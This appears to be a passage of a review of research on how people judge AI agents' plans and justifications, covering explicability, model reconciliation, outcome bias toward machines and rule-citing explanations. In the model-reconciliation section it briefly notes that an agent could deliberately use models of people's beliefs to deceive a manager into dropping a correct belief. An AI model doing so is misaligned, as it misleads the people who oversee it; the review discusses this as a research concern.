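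Twelve students received only these instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced the smallest sufficient set of corrections. People can therefore find minimal explanations, but these students mostly gave them only when asked to be brief. The students were also more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of particular alternatives.

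In the second experiment, 27 people took the commander's role and judged 12 routes each, using a map that might be wrong. They earned 50 points for correctly deciding whether a route was the best one or just workable. They lost 20 points for a wrong answer and 5 for getting an explanation, but none for skipping a map. The explanation was a set of corrections to the map. Depending on the case, it contained every correction, the smallest sufficient set, or only the corrections that affected the robot's chosen actions. The last kind showed that the route would work but not always that it was the best.

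Most people who asked for an explanation then gave the right answer, and they could usually tell when an explanation showed only that a route was workable. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, no group judged the routes without access to explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers were due to the explanations. Participants judged the quality of a route, given a goal they shared with the robot, and didn't rate whether the robot had acted acceptably.

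As expected, people asked for explanations at similar rates for the robot's optimal plans and the balanced ones, because both looked worse than necessary on the commander's map. They asked considerably less often about explicable plans. This supports the idea that explicability reduces the demand for explanations, although the paper's figures are hard to check. It reports 382 cases that required explanations and 65 others, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would give only 324 cases. The 2017 paper on the trade-off describes the same 27 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

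### When the agent does not know what the person believes

In these experiments the researchers knew exactly how the person's map differed from the robot's, but outside a laboratory an agent rarely has anything close to a complete copy of H. Kulkarni and colleagues built their copy for the car from a questionnaire, using the majority answer to each question. They left out two questions on which only 11 of the 20 drivers agreed. One was whether a car should signal whenever it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. Whether or not it signals, the car will go against what nearly half of these drivers want. *Explicability?* similarly questions how useful a model learned from a crowd can be for interactions with one person.

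An agent can learn more by talking to the individual. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) start with several possible models of the user and adjust the probability of each after every argument in a dialogue. In their example, two of eight equally likely models fit the agent's first argument. The user reports a confidence of 0.6 in that argument, which the program converts to a probability of 0.67 because people's stated confidence tends to distort probabilities. The probability of each model that fits then rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055. The method outperformed earlier methods of the same kind on dialogues from 184 people who discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an assistant.

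Another approach is to let the user ask for whatever is missing. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, gave 97 people the problem of a home robot that had lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation, which a program calculated from an assumed model of the user. The other group could choose follow-up questions. The group with follow-up questions averaged 2.60 correct answers on a four-question comprehension test, compared with 0.30 for the single-explanation group. Their average satisfaction was also higher, at 3.57 out of 5 compared with 2.94.

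The gap in comprehension is very large, and part of it probably reflects how much each group could read. A score of 0.30 on multiple-choice questions is lower than guessing would normally produce, which suggests that the single explanation left out most of what the test covered. The 37 people who asked more than one question scored 3.02, and the 11 who asked only one scored 1.18, but people in both groups chose when to stop. The experiment still shows that users can understand very little when an agent calculates a minimal explanation from a wrong guess about what they already know.

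Language models can find a mismatch without a full model of the user. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp "the greenish cup", a language model compares the question with the robot's records to check whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether it has detected one nearby, and whether the action is currently possible. The system then gives the user the mismatch it found as the explanation.

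In tests on 40 recorded situations, the system was always right when the problem was an undetected object, and right 79% of the time when a condition for the action was missing. Some errors arose because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

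Their system also handles a case that the basic formula ignores, in which the robot is wrong. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the program changes the robot's record. In ordinary model reconciliation, only the agent makes corrections, and they are wrong if its own model is wrong. A robot with a faulty sensor could therefore persuade the manager to give up a correct belief. An agent could also do this deliberately. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how an agent can use the same models of people's beliefs to lie and deceive.

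A designer might instead ask a language model to stand in for the person and judge whether a plan would seem explicable. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with GPT-4 in 20 situations that covered explicability and three related properties. GPT-4's answers closely matched those of 100 people. The researchers then added a statement that the human observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, and GPT-4 failed in 19 of the 20 situations. Current models are far more capable than that 2023 model, so the result is mainly a warning that a model can agree with people on ordinary cases without tracking what a particular observer knows.

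### People who cannot find the best plan

The cost-based formulas also assume that people work out the best plan under their own model and compare the agent's plan with it. *Explicability?* reports that almost all of this research assumed perfectly rational observers. The search-and-rescue results give reason to doubt this assumption, because in about a third of cases people asked for an explanation of an explicable plan even though it was already the best route on their own map.

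Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of checking a route and partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution. The scoring could easily have had a large effect. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so someone who was going to answer anyway would gain on average by giving up 5 points for an explanation if it raised their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although no route was impossible. The one-third figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would question an explicable plan in ordinary life.

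A correct model of the agent isn't enough for someone who can't work out the best plan from it. If a robot could take any of fifty routes through a hospital, a manager might know every locked door and still not see why the robot's route was the fastest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats this as a separate problem, which an agent can address by answering questions about particular alternatives or by simplifying its model. The survey adds that a plan can have several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting the corrections in an explanation therefore doesn't fully measure how good it is for a person.

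*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) warns that explanations may be of little use to a non-expert whose model of the task differs greatly from the robot's. When a task has no solution, there is no plan to compare with the expected one. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to this case, using corrections that show the person why the agent can't do what they asked.

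### When an expected action is still unwelcome

Explicability is meant to measure predictive expectations, but the ratings behind it may also reflect normative ones. Most of the questions that Kulkarni and colleagues put to drivers were about what the car "should" do. All 20 drivers said that it should signal before changing lanes, which is a view about good driving, but they might still predict that many cars won't. The delivery robot's plans received some of the lowest scores when it stacked cups on electronic devices, which raters may have found surprising, reckless or both. The two kinds of expectation mostly agreed in these tasks, so a high score could reflect either, and none of the experiments asked about them separately.

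The difference between expected and acceptable behaviour is clearer in model reconciliation. H, the human's model of the agent, can be perfectly accurate even when the agent behaves badly. Suppose the robot leaves the printer in front of a fire exit because its planner gives no weight to blocked exits. If it tells the manager this, the manager's corrected model will show that the fire exit was the best place to stop by the robot's criteria. The explanation then meets the formal requirement, but the manager has a better reason to object than before. The locked door is an easier case because the manager and the robot both want a quick delivery and differ only about a fact. Correcting the manager's belief about the door can be enough to make the corridor acceptable.

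## Do people judge an agent's decision by how it turned out?

The purchasing agent defended the £160 printer with a forecast of lower repair bills. Suppose the forecast was sound, but the printer breaks down in its first month. The manager may think the agent chose badly, even though the agent could not have known about the fault. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly than when it turns out well, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew.

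### Outcome bias in judgments of people

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, and Baron and Hershey had told the students to evaluate the thinking behind the decision.

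The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where nothing is hidden. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The effect has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, shows the same pattern in two waves of questions. In the first wave, the average ratings were 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists further examples from business decisions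 and ratings of footballers, and discusses outcome bias as a possible influence on trust in automation.

It is less clear that people are breaking their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count. The 44 who leaned the other way also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). But participants answered this question just after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had given.

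Outcomes can also be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey note that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Results also provide information about similar future decisions. If the manager can't see how the agent made its forecast, one broken printer is a reason to doubt the forecast, and five are a much stronger reason. Giving weight to results is a bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information, and people using an agent built on a language model rarely do.

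### Are machines judged by outcomes and humans by intentions?

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared reactions to the same action by a person and by a machine. The researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about one or the other. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can save half the people for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. The two options save the same number on average.

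People rated the politician's decision as more moral than the algorithm's when the decision-maker tried to save everyone and failed. They also favoured the politician when the attempt succeeded, but gave the two about equal moral ratings when the decision-maker chose the certain option. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and an algorithm that fails as defective.

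To look for a pattern across dozens of scenarios, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one rating from others:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is how wrong people thought the action was, H how harmful and I how intentional, each on a scale from 0 to 1. (The full model also allows for some people giving harsher ratings than others.) B₁ is the weight of harm when there is no intention, and B₂ is the weight of intention when there is no harm. The product term, HI, lets each matter more when the other is high, so if its weight, B₃, is large, serious harm looks much worse when someone meant it. The researchers fitted the formula separately for humans and machines. Hidalgo summarizes the result in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In the fitted formulas, harm on its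 own had a larger weight for machines, while the product had a larger weight for humans.

A follow-up by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gives complete formulas, including the constant that each starts from:

- **Human:** W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- **Machine:** W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

One of the scenarios describes a driver who swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Suppose readers rate the harm at 0.9 and the intention at 0.1. For a human driver, the formula gives 0.161 + 0.184 + 0.037 + 0.020, or about 0.40. For a machine it gives 0.199 + 0.301 + 0.022 + 0.014, or about 0.54. The same accident therefore gets a harsher verdict when a machine is driving. Other illustrative ratings produce different gaps:

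| Case | Harm | Intention | Wrongness, human | Wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Serious deliberate harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Deliberate act, little harm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

People judge the human more harshly than the machine for both deliberate acts. But the machine's score also rises, from 0.54 to 0.82, when serious harm is deliberate. Hidalgo's summary is too simple, because intention also matters for machines, though less than for humans.

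The summary's other claim, that people judge humans by their intentions, also needs qualifying. In the original book's data, harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in judgments of wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained no more than 2% for either. People considered the outcome when judging humans too, and they judged harm by humans more severely when they thought it was deliberate.

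The regression also can't show what caused the verdicts. The researchers randomly assigned readers to see a human or a machine, but the readers themselves rated harm and intention. Someone may rate an action as more harmful because they already think it is wrong. Many of the scenarios, unlike the tsunami, also leave out how likely the bad result was. A reader who blames a driverless car for the swerve may be inferring that its steering is faulty, which isn't outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense.

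### Contrary results

Some experiments find no difference in how people judge humans and machines. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes tests with two dilemmas in which an agent can let five people die or save them by causing one person's death. In the trolley dilemma, the agent diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the footbridge dilemma, it pushes someone off a bridge. People gave humans and AIs similar ratings for diverting the trolley. They rated pushing someone as more wrong than doing nothing, whether a human or an AI did it.

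The footbridge result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. Pushing the person leaves four more people alive than doing nothing, yet people thought it was worse for an AI to push. They evidently gave more weight to what the AI did to the person on the bridge than to the number of survivors.

Researchers disagree about when intent matters, even when the actor is human. Kupfer and colleagues found no evidence that intent matters more for some kinds of wrongdoing than for others. In *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), a close replication found a small difference. The difference in the earlier data also became statistically significant when the researchers reanalysed it with a model that doesn't assume the steps on a rating scale are evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues' regressions treat five-point ratings as evenly spaced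 numbers, so small differences between their coefficients deserve some caution.

### Describing a machine as able to plan or feel

If people judge machines differently because they imagine a different kind of mind, changing the machine's description should change their judgment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 625 people in the UK. Everyone read the same nine scenarios about a character called Alice, who did things such as digging up a grave with an excavator, giving women lower pay rises and causing a collision while directing traffic. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, which were described as capable or incapable of agency (planning and acting) and of experience (feelings such as pain or guilt).

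Agency made a difference, and experience had no reliable effect. The researchers' simplified formulas for machines are:

- **High agency:** W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- **Low agency:** W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

For the serious accident in the table above, the formulas give 0.44 for a high-agency machine, 0.56 for a low-agency machine and 0.40 for a human. Over all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between the human and machine formulas was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones.

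Zhang and colleagues conclude that when people see more agency in a machine, they give less weight to harm and more to intention. The evidence is better for the change in harm than for the change in intention. To simplify their formulas, the researchers dropped every term that was not significant in both regressions. One of the dropped terms reduces the weight of intention for high-agency machines. At the median harm rating of 0.4, restoring this term leaves that weight almost unchanged in one regression and lowers it in the other. The weight of harm still falls in both regressions at the median intention rating.

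Zhang and colleagues note that a marketing team could change how people judge a machine's mistakes by rewording the machine's description. People might react differently to the broken printer if a company called its purchasing software "a tool that filters a catalogue" rather than "an agent that plans your spending", even if the software and the reasons it gave stayed the same.

A company that stresses its agent's independence may make an accident seem more forgivable but also make the agent seem more responsible for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causal responsibility to an AI than to the human involved when the AI chose how to reach a goal, or chose the goal as well. When the human set both the goal and the means, they assigned more to the human. They also saw humans as more of a cause when the researchers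 swapped the two roles, even when both performed the same action. Social setting may matter too. Ayad's data description in *Attributions of Intent and Moral Responsibility to AI agents* (2024) reports that people appeared to judge an AI agent's wrongdoing more leniently when the agent was part of a human social network.

### Results that users caused themselves

In the studies so far, people read about decisions that someone else had made. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed two experiments in which participants made the final choices themselves, with advice from a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised whether the participant needed protective gear. Participants who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the simulation, but putting the gear on took time. The robot's sequence of right and wrong recommendations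 was fixed in advance, so people who worked with the same version of the robot had different results only because they chose differently.

Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. The benevolence items included "The robot is concerned about my welfare." In both experiments, people who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, after the researchers controlled for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice. Each extra correct choice went with a rise of about 0.13 points in the first experiment, which had 24 choices, and 0.10 points in the second, which had 45. In the second experiment, ten more correct choices would therefore go with a benevolence rating about one point higher.

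The other ratings were less consistent. Ratings of integrity rose with correct choices in the first experiment but not in the second. The evidence on ability was weak, partly because only 78 people in the first experiment completed those questions.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who felt good about their performance carried that feeling over to the robot. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign good and bad results at random, so people who understood the robot's messages well might have both made better choices and liked it more. Mood also may not be the whole explanation because, in the second experiment, people who followed the robot more often rated it as less benevolent than others with the same share of correct choices. More of their mistakes came from taking bad advice and fewer from ignoring good advice, so they had some reason to blame the robot.

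Some versions of the robot gave only a recommendation, while others reported what their sensors had detected or how confident they were. The analysis controls for these differences but doesn't test whether a better explanation weakened the link between results and ratings, which a designer of justifications would most want to know.

### Failure when people expected success

Expectations affect how people react to a failure. In *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 American adults read about either a patient who died after surgery or a lawsuit that ended in defeat. The decision-makers were human experts or jurors, or AI versions of them. Fairness ratings averaged 2.72 for humans and 2.28 for AIs on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

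People thought the AI had performed less consistently than the human, which went with lower fairness ratings. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which went with slightly higher ratings. The effect of perceived consistency was about three times as large. A manager may therefore judge the purchasing agent harshly over the printer if they think a machine ought to work every time, but may be more forgiving if they think it only did what its developers built it to do.

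In a second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job. Some read that experts had put their chance of success at 97%, and others read that it was 50%. People rated human and AI decisions as similarly fair when the chance was 50%, but rated the AI's decision as considerably less fair than the human's when it was 97%.

Jones-Jang and Park interpret this as disappointment that the AI fell short of the perfection people expect of machines. But in the job scenario, the 97% described the applicant's chances, based on an outstanding record, not the AI's accuracy. Rejecting such a strong applicant suggests a poor decision, so people could reasonably have rated the AI lower for it. That wouldn't explain why they rated only the AI lower, unless they assumed that a human interviewer had noticed something in the half-hour conversation that was missing from the applicant's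 record. Each participant also saw only one decision, which gave them little basis for judging consistency. Because every decision ended badly, the experiments can't show whether a good result would have made the AI's decision seem fair.

### Can a sound reason rescue a bad result?

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) divides blame for an AI agent into judgments about what it knew, what it wanted and what its action caused. A justification can change the first two judgments. The printer is still broken after the agent tells the manager about the repair forecast, but the forecast may show that the agent had good grounds for its choice.

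To find out how much this helps, an experimenter would need to vary the reason and the outcome independently. Some readers would learn that the agent relied on a sound repair forecast, and others that it took the first listing it found. Within each group, half would learn that the printer lasted and half that it broke. Few studies of AI agents come close to this design. In the tsunami scenario, the outcome varies but the justification for the choice stays the same, and Jones-Jang and Park's decision-makers give no reasons.

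*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) varied signs of an AI manager's competence separately from whether participants got a favourable result, such as being picked as the best player. An unfavourable result lowered ratings of the manager regardless of the competence cues. When the result was favourable, the cues slightly affected how competent the manager seemed. This suggests that a good reputation may not prevent people from rating an agent lower after an unfavourable result. The same may not be true of good reasons, which are different from signs of competence.

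Research on human decisions provides more evidence. In the replication of the bypass study, the physician's decision still had an average rating of 0.45 after the patient died, on the "correct" side of the scale. A sound reason therefore kept the decision from being judged wrong on average, but the death lowered its rating by more than a point.

Baron and Hershey also ran a test that varied both the decision and its outcome. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of women without cancer. Out of 100 women like her, 4 would have cancer and a positive X-ray, and 19 would have a false alarm. A positive result would therefore mean a 4 in 23 chance of cancer, or about 17%. Since this is still below 20%, the X-ray can't justify treatment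 and isn't worth its cost and risk. Forty-one students rated the physician's decision from −30 to 30:

| Physician's decision | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Did not order it | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The outcome changed the ratings by 6 to 8 points and the decision changed them by 18 to 21, so the students weren't judging by results alone. But they strongly preferred the worse decision, probably because ordering a test looks careful and seeing why it was the worse choice takes some arithmetic. The physician who was right to skip the X-ray got a negative rating even when the woman was healthy. People might likewise reject an agent's sound but unfamiliar reason, or accept a poor one that sounds careful, whatever the result.

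The timing of a reason may also matter. Sezer and colleagues (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found that outcome bias shrank when they drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking people to evaluate the decisions. A purchasing agent could do something similar by recording its repair forecast on the day it buys the printer. If the printer later broke, the manager could check what the agent had known and would have less reason to suspect that it made up the forecast afterwards. But Sezer's participants were judging other people, and the tsunami results suggest that machines may get less credit for good intentions.

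## Does citing a rule make a decision acceptable?

Even if the printer breaks down, the purchasing agent can defend its choice by citing the policy on approved sellers. The manager may understand the policy but still think the agent should have ignored it.

### Finding the rule that made the difference

An agent that plans with explicit rules can check whether a rule affected its choice. It makes a new plan that must include the alternative the user asked about, then reports which rules that plan would break. The result is a contrastive explanation that identifies a broken rule as the difference between the two plans.

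In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan apply this method to a program that schedules hospital nurses. Some constraints are absolute. For example, the program can't leave a shift empty or give a nurse two shifts on one day. It can break any of twenty other rules, but each breach adds a penalty, and the program tries to keep penalties as low as possible:

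- **Understaffing a shift** costs 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. If a night shift needs three nurses and has one, the penalty is 5 + (3 − 1) = 7.
- **Separating a nurse's two weekly days off** costs 3 points.
- **Ignoring a nurse's preference** costs 3 points. Eighteen of the rules record preferences, such as for a particular shift or day off.

The program's schedule for February 2024 breaks none of these rules. It gives Howard, who has no recorded preferences, the evening shift on 8 February. Suppose a user asks why he didn't get the day shift:

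1. The system turns the question into a constraint that rejects any schedule without Howard on the day shift on 8 February.
2. It runs the scheduling program again with this constraint.
3. It checks the new schedule for penalties and finds one of 3 points, because Yanni prefers day shifts and now has to work that night.
4. It looks up the English sentence stored with the broken rule and inserts it into a template.

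The user then reads that putting Howard on the day shift would break the rule that Yanni must get her preferred shift.

According to the explanation, "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would break a rule, but the program has not established this. There were so many schedules to search that the system stopped once it had gone five seconds without finding a better one, and used the latest one it had found. A note mentions that other schedules might break different rules, but leaves out the possibility that one might not break any.

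The explanation also leaves out the penalties, which determine how much each rule matters. Merhout and Inclezan gave understaffing a higher penalty than separate days off because it is a greater threat to the hospital. But if the program adds penalties together, it would leave a shift one nurse short (6 points) rather than ignore three preferences (9 points). Someone could accept every rule on the list and still object to that choice.

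Merhout and Inclezan showed this explanation, and a similar one about a nurse called Zelda, to 12 people. For each explanation, nine said it made sense without rereading, and at least ten rated their understanding as 4 or 5 out of 5. Three people wanted more information about Zelda's schedule, and five wanted more about Howard's. One thought the explanation should give all the reasons for the decision instead of the note.

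The survey had twelve participants, too few for precise percentages, and didn't compare this kind of explanation with any other. It tested whether people understood the reasons, but had no questions about whether the schedule was fair or whether Yanni's preference was a good enough reason to refuse Howard the shift. It therefore doesn't show whether people accepted the reasons.

### Rules with strict priorities

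If each breach carries a penalty, enough minor breaches can outweigh a serious one. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let designers prevent this by giving some rules strict priority over others. In their example, a robot is shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one, but it could walk out with the other without paying.

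The robot's rules are in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. The rule against stealing is G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)). G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must never leave the shop holding an object o that it hasn't bought. A lower-priority rule tells it to leave with everything the user wants. The cost of breaking either rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it:

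| What the robot could do | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot compares the options on theft and considers the items left behind only to break a tie, so no number of wanted items could justify a theft. Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and the robot buys the glasses.

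If the user asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. If asked further, it describes the theft this would have involved and the rule against it. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it admits that it could have avoided doing so without breaking a more important rule. It can also answer that an alternative was impossible or that the question rests on a false assumption. Without these options, an agent that had to cite a rule every time would need to invent one for choosing the glasses over the watch.

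Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers on 89 people recruited online, who read five conversations with the robot. The conversations came in three versions. One contained the full answers, and another replaced them with general statements such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." The third had the same content as the full answers, but in a stilted, almost literal translation of the logic.

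People who read the full answers were more likely than either of the other groups to agree that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also had more trust in its ability to "obey norms in a principled way" than people who read the stilted version, but not significantly more than people who read the general statements (p = 0.060). The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that naming the rules earns more trust than mentioning that rules exist. It also can't show how people react to a rule they disagree with, because few people would dispute a rule against shoplifting.

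### When the rules are complicated

*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) measured whether explanations helped people act correctly under a set of rules. The system treats each rule as an argument that can defeat certain others. When two agents want to move into the same space, they take turns citing rules until one has no reply. For example, an agent of rank 4 might claim right of way over an agent of rank 2, which could reply that it is on a task and the other is not. A task outweighs rank under these rules, so the lower-ranking agent would win. The explanation gives the winning argument and one that lost.

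An agent can cite a rule only if its own information shows that the rule applies. That information may be wrong, for example if the purchasing agent's list of approved sellers is out of date.

Thirty-five university students and staff played a game in which they steered an officer across a grid shared with eight software agents. Four of the agents had right of way over the player. Moves, delays and collisions used up fuel, and the player's score was the fuel left at the end. Each person played with two, four or nine rules, once with explanations on the screen as hints and once without. Players always had the rules on paper.

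Hints improved scores significantly more with nine rules than with two or four. Nine of the 12 people who played with nine rules said the hints were very useful and that they mainly relied on them. With two rules, six of the 11 players found the hints unhelpful, and scores were higher without them. An office manager can probably apply a one-line purchasing policy without help, but may need help when nine policies overlap.

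These groups were small, and players who relied on the hints may not have worked through the rules. Players also had no reason to consider whether a task *should* outweigh rank, because their score depended on predicting what the agents would do.

### Rules that the listener does not hold

Howard might understand why he didn't get the day shift but think a colleague's preference shouldn't decide it. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) simulated disagreements of this kind in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*. In their example, software agents decide whether to ring their owners' phones. Alice gets an urgent call from a family member during a meeting. Her agent has norms that favour ringing for urgent calls and for family, and one against ringing in meetings.

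Each agent learns how much to value each norm. Suppose Alice's agent values the urgency norm at 0.5, the family norm at 0.3 and the meeting norm at 0.6. The two norms in favour of ringing add up to 0.8, which is more than the meeting norm's 0.6, so the phone rings.

If Alice's agent gives no explanation, Bob's agent sees only that it broke the meeting norm and imposes a sanction, the equivalent of a scowl. Suppose Alice's agent instead cites urgency and family. Charlie's agent gives the urgency and meeting norms the same values as Alice's does, but it has no family norm, so it compares only urgency, at 0.5, with the meeting norm, at 0.6. It would have kept the phone silent, so it rejects the explanation and imposes the sanction. If it had valued urgency at 0.7, it would have accepted the explanation, but it would still have ignored the family norm.

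People can be more flexible than these agents. A manager who dislikes the approved-seller policy may still accept it as a reason because the company has the authority to set it. But if the listener neither agrees with a rule nor recognizes the authority of whoever set it, citing the rule only identifies what they disagree about.

Agrawal and colleagues then simulated whole societies of such agents. When agents weighed everyone's interests equally and explained themselves, those affected saw 89% of their actions as complying with norms, compared with 56% for agents that learned norms but gave no explanations. Part of this benefit comes from the simulation's assumptions. A neighbour in a library normally loses a point when a phone rings, but gains one if it accepts the explanation. Real people can accept that a call was urgent and still find the noise disturbing.

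In societies of selfish software agents, explanations raised the share of actions that seemed to comply from 49% to 68%, but the agents settled on the same norms as they did without explanations. Selfish neighbours accepted selfish reasons because they would have acted the same way. Acceptance can therefore rise without behaviour improving, at least among software agents.

The rules may also come from people the listener has never met. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that helps an elderly patient. If the patient refuses medication, the robot must decide whether to warn them that it will notify an overseer. It scores each possible action on seven duties, including preventing harm and respecting autonomy. A program learns from ethicists' judgments of example cases how large the differences between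 scores must be for one action to be better than another. Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into arguments that can justify the robot's choice. A patient could understand the whole argument and still think the ethicists gave too little weight to autonomy.

Enforcing a rule that people disagree with can damage the enforcer's standing. In an experiment in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, participants saw the police as less legitimate when officers punished acts the participants morally agreed with, and said they would be less willing to comply with the police in future. Users might react similarly to an agent that keeps citing a policy they consider wrong, although a refused purchase is much milder than a punishment.

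An agent can also let the listener change its rules. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) added this ability to the shopping robot in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*. The user can ask what the robot would have done if it didn't have to leave with everything, and it answers that it would simply have left the shop. The user can then make the change permanent. This lets people change a rule they reject, but it would be risky in a real shop because new rules take priority over old ones. Stopping malicious users from deleting moral rules is left to future work. Kasenberg and colleagues have not tested whether people find decisions more acceptable when they can change the rules.

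### The wording of a rule and its purpose

People who accept a rule may still think an agent applied it wrongly. In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart argued that the wording is enough to exclude ordinary cars. Fuller asked whether the rule also excludes a working Second World War truck that residents want to display as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it wouldn't endanger visitors, whom the rule is probably meant to protect.

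The approved-seller policy could cause the same problem. Its purpose is presumably to protect the company from dishonest sellers, but its wording forbids buying from a reputable manufacturer that nobody has added to the list and allows buying from an approved seller that has started selling counterfeits.

In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, both the wording of a rule and the intention behind it affected how people judged violations. Participants compared pairs of objects that might count as vehicles. Some chose which was the better example of a vehicle, some which was the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and some which was the bigger nuisance in a park.

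Earlier experiments separated a rule's wording from its purpose. In one, 200 volunteers judged possible violations of rules such as a homeowner's ban on shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the wording, while a guest with muddy bare feet goes against only the purpose. Across four such rules, participants had an estimated 62% chance of seeing a violation when an act broke only the wording and 22% when it went against only the purpose.

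A follow-up with 364 people found that this gap depended on whether the researchers also asked about moral blame. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that someone had broken the rule. When they didn't also have to judge blame, their average ratings were almost the same for acts that broke only the rule's wording (3.46) and acts that broke only its purpose (3.54). When they did, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45, respectively. A separate question about blame may lead people to interpret "broke the rule" more literally. Adding one could therefore also change people's answers about whether an AI agent broke a rule.

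*Judging facts, judging norms* describes a related effect in research on juries. Jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated how likely the defendant was to have committed the act.

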